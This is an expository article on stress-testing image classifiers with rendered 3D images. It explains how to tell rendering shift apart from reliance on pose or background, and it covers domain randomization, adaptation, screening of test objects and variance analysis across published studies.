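# Domain randomization and adaptation on rendered images: telling rendering shift from reliance on pose or background

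## Two explanations for a failure on a rendered image

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "school bus" or "teapot". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a label from the picture using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the network correctly labels most pictures in a large labelled collection. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose best-known version has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier's accuracy is the percentage of pictures it labels correctly, normally measured on photographs that come from the same source as the training photographs but were not used in training.

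Such photographs are a poor guide to rare situations, since few people photograph a school bus lying on its roof. Computer graphics offers a way round the shortage. A researcher can take a 3D model of a bus, turn it over in a virtual scene, compute a picture and run the classifier on it. If the label comes out wrong, there are two explanations. Perhaps the classifier cannot recognize an upturned bus. Or perhaps it copes badly with computer-generated pictures, with their clean surfaces and simplified light, and would have labelled a photograph of an upturned bus correctly. Robotics engineers, who train machines in simulation and then run them in the physical world, face a version of the same problem, and two remedies are common there. Domain randomization varies the incidental features of the rendered pictures at random. Domain adaptation gives the network some extra training on the new kind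 of image. (A "domain" here is a source of images with a character of its own, such as photographs, or the output of one renderer.)

### How a rendered stress test works

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, described the test in a form that fits most later versions. A renderer R is software that computes a picture, R(φ), from a set of parameters φ = {V, T, B, C, L}. V is the corner points of the object's mesh, a surface of small triangles; T is the texture images that cover the surface; B is the background, C the camera and L the lighting. To change the pose, the team changed only V, using three angles of rotation and three shifts of position. The classifier, Google's Inception-v3, takes the picture and returns a probability for each class. Its weights stayed fixed throughout.

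One study used 30 objects from road traffic and a plain background in ImageNet's average colour, because classifiers can sometimes label a photograph from its background alone. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83.23% of images across 36 upright views of each object. When poses were drawn at random from the full range that kept the object's centre in the frame, under three strengths of lighting, the model labelled the median object correctly in 3.09% of images.

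Later tools have made this kind of test routine. In *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), the user collects meshes and environments, picks the "controls" to vary, and chooses a search policy that determines which combinations to render. The software then runs the classifier on each picture and logs where it fails. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues, 2023) instead provides a fixed set of 88,328 renders covering 151 ImageNet classes, with 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures and 7 light intensities. The newest of these tests, *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026), has 2,618 meshes and nine continuous parameters: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background colour. It varies all nine together, renders 5,000 pictures per mesh, and then uses regression to estimate each parameter's influence on the classifier's margin. The margin is the score for the correct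 class minus the highest score for any other class, so a negative margin is a wrong answer.

A *factor* is a scene property that the tester varies on purpose, such as pose, background or size. Its *ordinary value* is one that is common in the training photographs (an upright chair), and an *unusual value* is one that is rare or absent there (an upturned chair). *Rendering settings* are the properties the test is not about, typically lighting, surface texture, camera parameters and image noise. The same property can be a factor in one test and a setting in another. For example, lighting is a setting for Alcorn and colleagues, who study pose, but a factor for Galella and colleagues, who study how much lighting matters.

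### What 80, 60 and 25 can mean

In an invented example, a classifier scores 80% on photographs, 60% on renders of objects in ordinary poses, and 25% on renders of the same objects in unusual poses. The drop from 80% to 60% occurs while the pose is still ordinary, so the likely cause is *rendering shift*, the change in a model's behaviour caused by an image being computer-rendered instead of photographed. The drop from 60% to 25% occurs with the same renderer, so the likely cause is the pose. This second drop is usually summarized as the *gap*, the accuracy on unusual poses minus the accuracy on ordinary poses, which here is −35 percentage points.

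Neither reading is reliable, partly because real counterparts to the step from 80 to 60 vary widely between classes. Leclerc and colleagues rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes in easy poses on a white background and compared the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used network, with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs of the same class. Accuracy for the bowl was 17.5% on renders and 84.0% on photographs, while accuracy for the baseball was 100% on renders and 66.0% on photographs. A uniform penalty for being a render could not produce both results. The renders show one particular object on a clean background, while the photographs show many different objects amid clutter, so the comparison mixes rendering shift with differences in the things depicted. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) avoids some of this mixing by pairing real and synthetic pictures of the same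 individual objects, in this case lunar rocks, and comparing how a detection program performs on each.

The gap of −35 has a different weakness. It measures how much unusual poses lower accuracy on renders, but the question was how much they lower accuracy in general. Answering it requires the accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual poses, which is missing. The table splits the whole 55-point loss, from 80 to 25, under three invented values for that accuracy.

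| Photographs, unusual poses (invented) | Points lost to pose alone | Points lost to rendering alone | Extra points lost when both are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| 70% | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 30% | 50 | 20 | −15 |

If the figure is 45%, the two causes add up and the gap on renders accurately measures the effect of pose. If the figure is 70%, the classifier handles real upturned chairs rather well, and most of the gap exists only because the upturned chair is also a render. This could happen if the network falls back on fine surface detail when an outline is unfamiliar, and the renders lack that detail. The idea is plausible, since *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work which found that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their fine detail, probably because their textures are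 less varied. If the figure is 30%, pose does more damage on photographs than the renders suggest, because rendering already causes errors on some of the pictures that the classifier would have got wrong because of pose.

Testers usually have only three of the four numbers and must infer the fourth. Measuring it requires either real photographs with controlled viewpoints, which are laborious to collect, or a physical reconstruction of the rendered scenes, which Leclerc and colleagues tried on a small scale.

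Even a drop due entirely to pose can have more than one cause. *Factor reliance* is the dependence of a model's correct answers on a factor staying at its ordinary values. It may come from a misleading *cue*, which is any image property the model uses to reach its answer, such as texture, shape or background. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class is a *shortcut*. Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug containing different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and as the mixture changed, its answers shifted towards labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle". Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. Reliance may also come from *coverage failure*, in which the training data include few or no examples of a factor value and no misleading cue is involved. For example, a network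 that has never trained on the underside of a bus may be unable to identify a bus from below.

### Randomizing a test and randomizing training

The phrase "domain randomization" covers two procedures. *Randomized testing* means drawing the rendering settings at random while testing a fixed, already trained model. If the model fails on the upturned chair under one lamp, the tester can try several hundred lamps, textures and cameras. A failure that persists is harder to blame on any one of them, though every test image is still a render. *Randomized training* means drawing the rendering settings at random while training on renders, which produces a new model. Hofmeijer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of object detection, which involves finding objects in a picture as well as naming them. They describe synthetic data as either an "enabler", which improves a model through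 training, or a "probe", which exposes its failures, and add that researchers have explored the probe much less.

In robotics, "domain randomization" nearly always means randomized training. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network on simulated pictures alone to locate objects on a real table. For every training picture they randomized the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot, the number and position of the lights, the camera's position and field of view, the number and shape of distracting objects, and the image noise. The textures were deliberately crude, such as flat colours and checker patterns. The researchers hoped that, with enough variety in simulation, the real world would look to the network like one more variation. Roboticists call the differences between simulation and the physical world the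 "reality gap". It is closely related to rendering shift, but the term usually applies to models trained on renders and then used on photographs, whereas the classifier in a stress test is trained on photographs and then tested on renders.

Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, give the training objective as a formula. Let x stand for the relevant content of the scene (which object it is, say), e for the irrelevant settings, o(x, e) for the picture that the renderer makes from both, and y for the label. With the network f written out, training minimizes

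$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DR}} = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\big[\,l\big(f(o(x,e)),\,y\big)\,\big].$$

The loss l grows as the network's answer departs from the label, and the 𝔼s average over settings, over scene contents, and over labels given both. The objective is a small average loss across all the settings the renderer can draw.

Minimizing it teaches the network to ignore e, provided that e carries no information about y. For example, if every chair in a photograph collection stands in warm light and every stool in cold light, the colour of the light predicts the label, and a network that uses it will do well. If a renderer instead chooses the light independently of the object, half the chairs and half the stools get warm light, and guessing from the light is right only half the time. Training therefore pushes the network away from using the light.

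Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a limited version of the claim for a network that handles x and e in separate terms, with weights W_x and W_e, plus a constant b. If g(e) is the average loss when the settings equal e, the total loss is the average of g over all settings, so it cannot be lower than g(e*), where e* is the most favourable setting. A network with W_e = 0 can match g(e*) at every setting by adding to b the amount e* would have contributed, so using e cannot lower the minimum loss. The proof assumes that the two kinds of information are separable, which Rabinovitz and colleagues call idealistic. It shows that ignoring e is among the best solutions, but not that training will arrive there.

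Randomizing a feature can teach a network to use it if the feature carries information about the training task. Rabinovitz and colleagues studied training without human labels, in which the network learns to match a picture to a later picture of the same scene and to tell it from pictures of other scenes. If each scene keeps its own random texture, the texture identifies the matching picture, so the network learns to use it. They avoid this by rendering the two pictures with different random settings. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) make a related point about robots in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*. The random variation need not be realistic, but it must not change whatever defines the task. If a robot has to reach a red target, for example, the target's colour must stay the same. Because randomization changes what a model learns, a tester who randomizes pose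 during training gets a model that depends less on pose, but finds out little about the photograph-trained model suspected of relying on it.

### Adapting a classifier before the test

*Ordinary-value adaptation* means further training a photograph-trained model on renders in which the factor keeps its ordinary value. For example, the classifier trains on renders of upright chairs and is then tested on renders of upturned ones. In the invented example, the aim would be to raise accuracy on upright renders from 60% to about 80%, so that rendering reduces accuracy only slightly at ordinary poses, and then to measure how far accuracy still falls at unusual ones.

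There are two common ways to adapt a photograph-trained network to rendered images, and they differ in how much of the network can change. The network's early and middle layers turn a picture into several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features, and the final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. *Linear evaluation* replaces the final layer and trains only the new one, so the features stay the same and only their weights for each class change. *Full fine-tuning* starts from the same photograph-trained weights and updates all of them, so the features can change too. Even linear evaluation can shift weight from one cue to another.

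Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, did both with 11 pretrained models. They rendered objects from 54 categories and gave each factor a "canonical" value that mimicked how objects usually appear in photographs. They trained on those values, then tested on held-out objects while varying one factor at a time. With linear evaluation, the models averaged 72.26% on held-out objects at the canonical values, and the pose gap averaged −42.03 points. Whether those 42 points measure reliance on pose depends on how much of the rendering shift the new layer removed and what else it changed.

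A tester who gets a result like 80, 60 and 25 can reasonably respond in four ways. The first is to leave the classifier unchanged, keep only 3D models that it already recognizes in ordinary poses, and attribute later failures to the pose. Alcorn and colleagues filtered their models this way, cutting about 100 purchased models down to 30. The second is to randomize the rendering settings during the test and count only the failures that persist, which avoids relying on any single lighting rig or texture. The third, used by Ibrahim and colleagues, is to adapt the classifier to ordinary renders first, so that unfamiliarity with rendering doesn't affect the comparison. The fourth is to distrust any adapted model, because training on renders may change its reliance on the cues being tested. Ibrahim and colleagues' own results give this concern some support, since full fine-tuning raised accuracy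 at the canonical values but widened the average pose gap.

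## The case for testing the classifier unchanged on screened renders

The simplest way to deal with rendering shift is to choose the test objects carefully and leave the classifier unchanged. The tester renders a collection of 3D models in ordinary poses, runs the classifier on the images and discards every model it labels wrongly. The tester then turns the remaining objects over, keeping the renderer, meshes and textures the same. If the classifier now fails, rendering alone cannot be the reason, because the classifier correctly labeled renders of the same objects in ordinary poses.

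Screening leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so the model tested is the model in use. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, put a new final layer on their networks and measured them with that layer attached. Screening also suits commercial models that outsiders can use only by sending an image over the internet and reading the output.

The weak point is the word "alone". A failure that rendering cannot produce by itself may still need rendering as well as the pose.

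### How far accuracy falls on screened objects

Alcorn and colleagues kept only 3D models that had detailed surface textures, produced renders people could mistake for photographs, and were recognized by Inception-v3 with high confidence. They avoided public collections of 3D models because a classifier may label such renders correctly even when they look unrealistic, so a correct label is weak evidence of a good render. To screen each model with the classifier, they stood the object upright and turned it through a full circle in 30-degree steps at three distances from the camera. Inception-v3's accuracy was 83.23% on these 36 views and 77.45% on ImageNet photographs, so the renders that passed screening were, if anything, slightly easier to classify than photographs.

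Accuracy later collapsed to a median of 3.09% in the pose test, which randomly varied the object's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the camera as well as its three angles of rotation. The test therefore covered more than upturned objects, though the result is often read as being about them. The screening had used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, whereas the pose test let depth vary over a range of 28, which changes how large the object appears. Correct answers clustered at positions near the camera.

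The team started from poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and resampled one parameter at a time. The median failure rate was 83% for pitch (tipping forwards or backwards), 81% for roll (tipping sideways) and 69% for yaw (turning about the vertical axis). Changing the distance, and so the object's size in the frame, caused failures about as often as pitch or roll, at 81%. The rates for the two position parameters were lower, at 49% and 42%.

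A separate test on ball-like objects supports the reading that orientation matters. The network kept much higher accuracy on them across the pose space. A ball looks nearly the same from every side, so a random pose changes its place and size in the picture but hardly changes its outline. If rendering and random placement were enough to make the network fail, it should have failed on the balls too.

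For the main test in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) built ObjectPose, a set of 27,540 renders in which each object stays near the centre at a fixed distance and rotates about one axis at a time in steps of two degrees. Of about 30 objects, they kept the 17 for which a ResNet-50 labelled over 90% of the images correctly within 10 degrees of upright, and they counted all poses beyond 10 degrees as unusual. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points between the usual and unusual poses. The drops ranged from 14.5 points, for Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, to 45.5 points.

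These drops are far smaller than the 80 points in Alcorn and colleagues' test. The two studies used different networks, objects and backgrounds, but part of the reason is probably that ObjectPose changes so little at once. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes and randomly shrank them, the drop relative to upright objects ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points.

They also tested whether renders screened with one network were suitable for others. All 38 networks scored higher on the upright renders than on ImageNet photographs, and most scored above 80% on the renders. So an inability to recognize rendered objects does not explain the low scores at unusual poses.

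### What photographs add

The most direct way to check a rendered failure is to test the classifier on a photograph of a similar object in the same pose. Alcorn and colleagues found internet photographs of the exact real counterparts of 17 additional objects, such as a particular model of Mercedes. They erased the object from each photograph and rendered the 3D version into the gap in a matching pose. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the render the same top label in 40 of 56 pairs (71.43%). In the other 16, the label changed although the pose did not. Some of those changes may be harmless swaps between similar classes of car, but rendering clearly changes some predictions even when the 3D models are good.

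The team then worked in the other direction, from real failures to renders. They collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced each as a render. When the photograph looked unlike typical ImageNet pictures, the network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders. When it looked ordinary, the network labelled about 45% of the renders correctly. This establishes that the network misclassifies some real photographs of odd poses, but it gives little evidence of how often, because the team collected only failures. For the same reason, the design couldn't reveal the case that would count most against the screening argument, a photograph of an upturned bus that the network labels correctly while it mislabels the matching render. Finding that case would have required photographs of odd poses chosen without regard to the network's answer.

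Abbas and Deny came closer to such a sample with Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. They took 1,000 frames from each of 10 categories, including benches, toasters and bananas, and compared them with photographs of the same categories from ImageNetV2, a newer set collected in the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower on the frames than on the photographs, but four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the frames.

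Abbas and Deny suggest that the difference between the 5.2 points on real objects and the 29.5 on renders arises because people walking around an object don't reach the extreme views that a renderer can produce. This is reasonable, since someone circling a toilet films its sides and back but never its underside. Abbas and Deny had left out rotations of a truck about its vertical axis, on the grounds that these do not produce unusual poses, and a walk around a parked truck gives much the same views. But the two tests also use almost entirely different categories, and only one of them uses renders, so rendering may account for some of the 29.5 points. Ruling that out would require photographs of upturned objects.

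A more recent experiment gives some indication of the relative size of the two effects. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes FoCal, a method that tries to undo an unusual view before classification. A generative model produces pictures of the object from other angles, and FoCal gives the classifier the one that looks most typical, as scored by two large models trained on internet images. On CO3D frames where the classifier had given the correct class a probability below 0.3, the paper reports an accuracy gain of 43.8%.

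FoCal replaces a real frame with a synthetic picture, which removes the awkward view but adds whatever harm synthetic images do. Accuracy still rises, so for those frames the view appears to have hurt more than the synthesis. Two things weaken this inference. The researchers picked frames that the classifier was already doing badly on, and almost any change to such frames will tend to help. The classifier was also a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, that had been further trained on objects cut out from their backgrounds, and the generated pictures are cut-outs too.

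### A failure that needs both causes

A screened object can still mislead, as an invented example shows. The margin is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and an answer is right when the margin is positive. Suppose a photograph of an upright chair has a margin of 3, rendering lowers the margin by 1.5, turning the chair over lowers it by 2, and the two reductions add.

| Picture of the chair | Margin | Answer |
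|---|---|---|
| Photograph, ordinary pose | 3 | right |
| Render, ordinary pose | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | right |
| Photograph, unusual pose | 3 − 2 = 1 | right |
| Render, unusual pose | 3 − 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | wrong |

The rendered chair passes the screen, but the classifier gets it wrong when it is upside down. A tester who has only the renders will blame the pose, yet the classifier would have recognized the same upside-down chair in a photograph. The error occurs only when the rendering shift and the unusual pose combine.

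Let m be the classifier's margin on the ordinary photograph, r the drop in margin from rendering, and p the drop from the unusual pose. The screen keeps an object when r is less than m. At the unusual pose, the classifier fails on the photograph when p is greater than m, but on the render when p is greater than m − r. A failure on the render is therefore misleading when p is between m − r and m, because the classifier would still get the photograph right. The width of this range is r. In the example, the range runs from 1.5 to 3, and p is 2, so the failure is misleading.

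How much this matters depends on how many poses fall in the band. For the median object in Alcorn and colleagues' test, the classifier failed on about 97% of the sampled poses. Pose and rendering together could explain most of those failures only if nearly all the pose effects lay within one narrow range, which is hard to believe when the poses run from a slight tilt to a bus upside down and far away. The objection is stronger for a network that loses only 14.5 points, since a modest rendering effect could account for much of that drop.

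Assuming that the effects of rendering and pose simply add may also overstate what the screen can tell us. If missing surface detail hurts more when the outline is unfamiliar, rendering will reduce accuracy more at the unusual pose than at the ordinary one, and screening upright renders cannot measure the extra loss. *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025) reports a related experiment on captioning. A robot arm held a camera directly above real objects and 3D-printed versions of them, and vision-language models, which accept pictures and reply in text, described what was there. On CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches reference captions, the best model overall, Qwen 2.5 VL, scored 1.43 for the real objects and 0.60 for the printed ones. A printed copy is not a render, but it too loses much of the original's material and surface. So changing an object's appearance can greatly reduce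 performance when the view is unusual. Because the camera only looked straight down, the experiment can't show whether the drop would have been smaller from the side.

A result from Abbas and Deny supports the screening argument. When they combined rotation with shrinking, most networks' chance of being right was close to the product of their chances under each change separately. If rendering combined with pose in the same way, screening would work well. An object that the classifier recognizes in nearly every ordinary render would have a rendering factor close to 1, which would barely change the product. But they made both changes inside renders, and whether rendering itself behaves like another independent factor remains untested.

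A stricter screen would narrow the band. Besides a correct label, the tester could require the margin on an ordinary render to match the margin on a photograph of the same object, which would keep r small. This requires matched photographs like those in Alcorn and colleagues' 56 pairs, but they reported labels and no margins for those pairs.

### What the screen selects

Screening also changes which objects are tested. ResNet-50 scored 93% on the upright ObjectPose renders against 76.1% on ImageNet, so the objects that Abbas and Deny kept are much easier to classify than the typical ImageNet picture. A screen like this would exclude the bowl that Leclerc and colleagues rendered, which ResNet-18 recognized well in photographs but far less often in renders, so the test would give no results for it.

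Screening could bias the measured drop in either direction. An object that starts near 100% has more points to lose than one that starts at 40%, which makes the drop larger, but easy objects probably also have larger margins, which should protect them when the pose changes. Luck adds a small bias too, because Abbas and Deny used the same upright images to choose the objects and to measure ordinary accuracy. An object that barely passed 90% would probably do a little worse on fresh upright images. That bias is trivial beside an average drop of 29.5 points, but it would matter in a test that found a drop of 3.

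However, the alternative can be harder to interpret. *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin* (Gutbier, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, reprints the results for the *PUG* renders. ResNet-50 scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs, 38.0% on *PUG* images in which objects turn about the vertical axis, and 23.6% when the objects were pitched. The second drop, of 14 points, plausibly reflects the pose. The first, of 43 points, could come from the rendering, the backgrounds or the particular objects, and the scores alone cannot separate them. The best classifier reached 37.5% on Gutbier's own renders of seven ImageNet classes, which combine changes in six factors and so leave the same question open.

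### Screened tests of newer models

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest successor to these experiments. The team chose 3D models for 51 ImageNet categories and required Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 to label each one correctly when upright. They also rejected objects such as balls, which look alike from every angle, so pose ought to matter for the objects they kept. From 180 random rotations of each object, they picked one that EfficientNet recognized and, where there was one, one that it got wrong. The test-takers saw each picture without a background and chose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The team left EfficientNet out of the comparison because they had used its mistakes to choose the images and labels.

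| Tested on the images of Ollikka and colleagues | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| People, unlimited viewing time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

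The human scores show that the rotated pictures contain enough information to identify the objects. The networks' accuracy drops are larger than random poses would cause, since 45 of the 96 rotated pictures were included because a strong network failed on them. Even on the 51 rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the vision-only networks averaged only 80.0%.

To separate the effect of viewpoint from the difference between natural and synthetic images, Ollikka and colleagues also tested the five vision-only networks on objects within 10 degrees of upright, and the networks scored between 91.1% and 100%. They argue that, since both renders show the same object without a background, any difference in performance "can only be caused by rotation". This is correct for the two renders, because only the rotation changed, but it does not show that the networks would have failed on a photograph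 of the rotated object. The 10-degree check cannot settle that either, because it measures the effect of rendering only at ordinary poses, and the chair in the margin example would pass it.

Both Gemini versions lost under 3 points, so an unusual pose and rendering together had almost no effect on them on these pictures, and there is little drop to explain. Choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 1,000, though, and a harder format might reveal a drop. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that different training data might explain Gemini's advantage.

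No tests seem to apply this kind of screening to the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Singhal and colleagues' rendered test is the closest in date, but they removed objects with misleading or overlapping labels, which is a looser condition than requiring the classifier to be correct in ordinary poses. Their CLIP-based classifier was right on 12.0% of renders at the worst viewpoints, and FoCal raised this to 62.0%. The 12.0% is low partly because they ranked the viewpoints by the probability the classifier gave to the correct class.

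Other recent work on rotation tests tasks other than naming the object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can tell how far an object has turned, which a model could get wrong while naming the object perfectly. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests newer image models, including DINOv3 and SigLIP2, on marking out regions of a picture, and reports that performance typically declines as the view moves away from the reference views.

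*Which Way Is Up?* (2026) avoids rendering. It compares how accurately models reconstruct 3D scenes from the same real photographs, upright and rotated, so any loss of accuracy comes from the rotation. A classifier could be tested the same way with almost no extra work. But rotating a photograph only turns the picture in its own plane. A photograph taken from above of a bus on its roof shows parts that no rotated photograph of an upright bus contains. Abbas and Deny tested Noisy Student EfficientNet models that handled rotated images very well, probably because their training had included them, but still lost accuracy when the object itself turned in depth.

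## The case for randomizing the rendering settings during the test

An object that passes the screen can still be misclassified upside down because of the settings used in one render. Suppose the only lamp in the virtual scene hangs overhead. Turning a chair over puts the seat in shadow and lights the underside, so the shadow, rather than the pose, may mislead the classifier. Rendering the chair a thousand times under the same lamp would reproduce the error without showing its cause. Randomized testing instead varies the lamp and the other rendering settings.

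When a model fails on a single picture, either the pose or the render style could be responsible. If it fails on three hundred pictures with the same pose but different light, surfaces and lenses, the pose is a more likely cause because the pictures have less else in common. They still share the 3D model and the rendering software, so the test can't rule those out.

### The procedure

1. Choose the 3D models and the factor values, such as upright and upturned.
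2. Choose a range for each rendering setting and draw one complete combination, such as a lamp position, a brightness, a texture, a lens and a noise level.
3. Render every object at every factor value under that one combination, and record the classifier's accuracy at each value.
4. Repeat with fresh combinations.
5. Average the accuracy at each factor value over all the draws, and subtract to get the gap.
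6. Compare how much accuracy changes with the factor and how much it changes from draw to draw.

Reusing each draw at every factor value matters because some lamps and textures are harder than others. If the upright chairs happened to get the easy lamps, the lamps would add to the gap. Reusing draws takes no extra work, since a random number generator started from the same number, called the seed, produces the same draws again.

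Drawing camera positions from the full sphere in effect randomizes the pose, because a low camera pointing up shows the underside of an upright chair, much as turning the chair over would. When pose is the factor being tested, the random camera settings should be limited to the lens, the exposure and small shifts of position.

### An analysis of variance on invented numbers

The table gives the accuracy of two imaginary classifiers, in per cent, under four draws of the settings.

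| Draw | A, upright | A, upturned | A, gap | B, upright | B, upturned | B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 37 | −34 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | 35 | −26 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 28 | −28 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| 4 | 52 | 20 | −32 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | −30 | 60 | 30 | −30 |

Both classifiers have an average gap of −30 points. Classifier A does worse on upturned chairs under all settings. Classifier B recognizes them well under draws 1 and 2 but never under draws 3 and 4, which might be the dim ones. If so, it fails only when the chair is upturned and the light is dim.

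Analysis of variance is a standard way to split the spread in such a table into parts. Each part is a sum of squares, the total of squared distances from an average. For classifier A, the average of all eight numbers is 45. The two pose averages, 60 and 30, are each 15 away from it, so pose contributes 15² for each of the eight cells, or 1,800. The averages of the four draws are 54, 48, 42 and 36, which are 9, 3, 3 and 9 away from 45. The squares of these distances add up to 180, and each draw covers two cells, so the settings contribute 360. The total spread is 2,180, which leaves 20 after subtracting the contributions of pose and settings.

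| Part of the spread | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Settings | 360 | 1,800 |
| Left over | 20 | 1,800 |

The leftover part measures how much the gap changes from draw to draw, and so how well it persists over many settings. The usual test divides each part by the number of independent comparisons behind it (one for pose, three for the leftover), then divides the pose result by the leftover result. For A the ratio is 1,800 to 6.7, or 270. For B it is 1,800 to 600, or 3, well short of the 10.1 that statisticians conventionally require with so few draws. The average gap alone would not show this difference between A and B. With one accuracy per cell, the leftover also includes chance variation from the limited number of pictures, and separating that from real changes in the gap takes several batches of pictures per cell.

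Reusing the draws reduces the uncertainty in A's gap. Comparing the upright and upturned columns within each draw gives the gap a standard error of 1.8 points. It would have been 5.6 points if the columns had come from unrelated draws with the same spread.

The split between pose and settings also depends on the ranges the tester chooses. Drawing lamps from a narrow range would shrink A's 360 to almost nothing and make pose look responsible for nearly everything. A claim that pose matters five times as much as the settings therefore means little without the ranges. The same applies to the regressions of Galella and colleagues, which estimate the influence of pose-like and lighting parameters in one model.

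### Three lighting levels

Alcorn and colleagues ran a small version of this check in 2018, using three fixed lighting levels instead of random draws. Each level combined ambient light, which reaches all surfaces equally, with a directional light pointing straight down. The directional and ambient intensities were 1.2 and 1.6 at the bright level, 0.4 and 1.0 at medium, and 0.2 and 0.5 at dark. For each of the 30 objects, they measured Inception-v3's accuracy over random poses at each level and took the largest difference between any two levels. The median of these differences was 2.29 percentage points.

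Accuracy was low at every light level, which supports the paper's conclusion that changes in lighting would not alter the network's weakness to unusual poses. But the result is poor evidence that lighting matters little, because median accuracy was only 3.09%, leaving hardly any room for worse light to lower it. If an object scored 2% in the dark and 4.3% in bright light, the difference would be only 2.3 points, even though its accuracy had more than doubled.

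Lighting could have had a larger effect on the upright views, where accuracy was 83.23%. But the team used medium lighting for all its other experiments, so the gap between upright and other poses in bright and dark lighting is unknown. If dark lighting had cut upright accuracy to 40%, much of the failure in the dark would not have been due to pose.

Alcorn and colleagues also compared the labels the network gave at three lighting levels. For each object, they listed the 50 most frequent labels at each level, then divided the number on all three lists by the number on at least one. The median score was 47.10%, which corresponds to roughly 29 to 36 labels common to all three lists. They read this as a sign that certain poses attract certain labels regardless of lighting. That may be right, but some of the overlap may have a different source, since 132 labels appeared for every one of the 30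 objects across all the random poses. The network seems to give certain labels to strange renders in general, and those labels would recur under any lighting, whether or not the pose caused them.

### Many backgrounds, one mug

In 2021 Leclerc and colleagues built randomization into *3DB*, which lets a user combine controls for orientation, zoom and background in a single run and then separate their effects. They tested ResNet-18 on 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes, rendered at random positions, orientations and scales on 20 backgrounds. Average accuracy on a background called "gray pier" was a fifth of that on "factory yard". Accuracy depended on the background much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

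Combining the controls also revealed a failure like classifier B's. ResNet-18 was generally very accurate on the orange at double zoom, but that zoom made it fail against one sunlit mountain scene. A test that varied only the zoom or only the background could easily have missed this.

The backgrounds are panoramic photographs that record how bright each part of the real scene was, and the renderer uses them to light the object. Changing the background therefore also changes the lighting, which makes the pictures more realistic but means the two settings don't vary independently.

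Leclerc and colleagues placed one coffee mug on 408 backgrounds. The backgrounds with the highest accuracy tended to have tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and those with the lowest had tags such as "indoor", "city" and "building". People keep mugs indoors, so a network that used the setting as a clue should have shown the reverse pattern. The team suggests clutter as the explanation, and found that accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. That is plausible, but open skies and indoor rooms also light a mug differently, and the edge count cannot separate the effect of clutter from that of lighting.

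A more basic problem is that ResNet-18 rarely recognizes the bowl or the mug even in the easy renders on a white background. It recognized the bowl 17.5% of the time and the mug 13.4%, compared with 42% for ImageNet's mug photographs. The appendix lists only one mug among the 3D models, so the mug on the 408 backgrounds is almost certainly the same one. It would not have passed the screens that Alcorn and colleagues or Abbas and Deny applied.

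The background results therefore can't show how often a busy street would cause the classifier to misidentify a photographed mug. The ranking of backgrounds is more reliable, since every picture used the same mesh and renderer, but it applies to an object the network barely recognizes. Clutter may hurt recognition more when the evidence for "mug" is already weak, and the classifier might still recognize a photographed mug against the same street. The 408 backgrounds also give a precise result for only one mug, whose shape and glaze never change.

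The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy here. The second most frequent answer for the mug was "birdhouse" on a pond background and "traffic light" on a sidewalk, though neither object was in the scene. Rendering shift alone should produce much the same wrong answers on every background. Wrong answers that change to suit the background are evidence that the network uses it as a cue, even when it recognizes the mug poorly.

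### When a setting is also a cue

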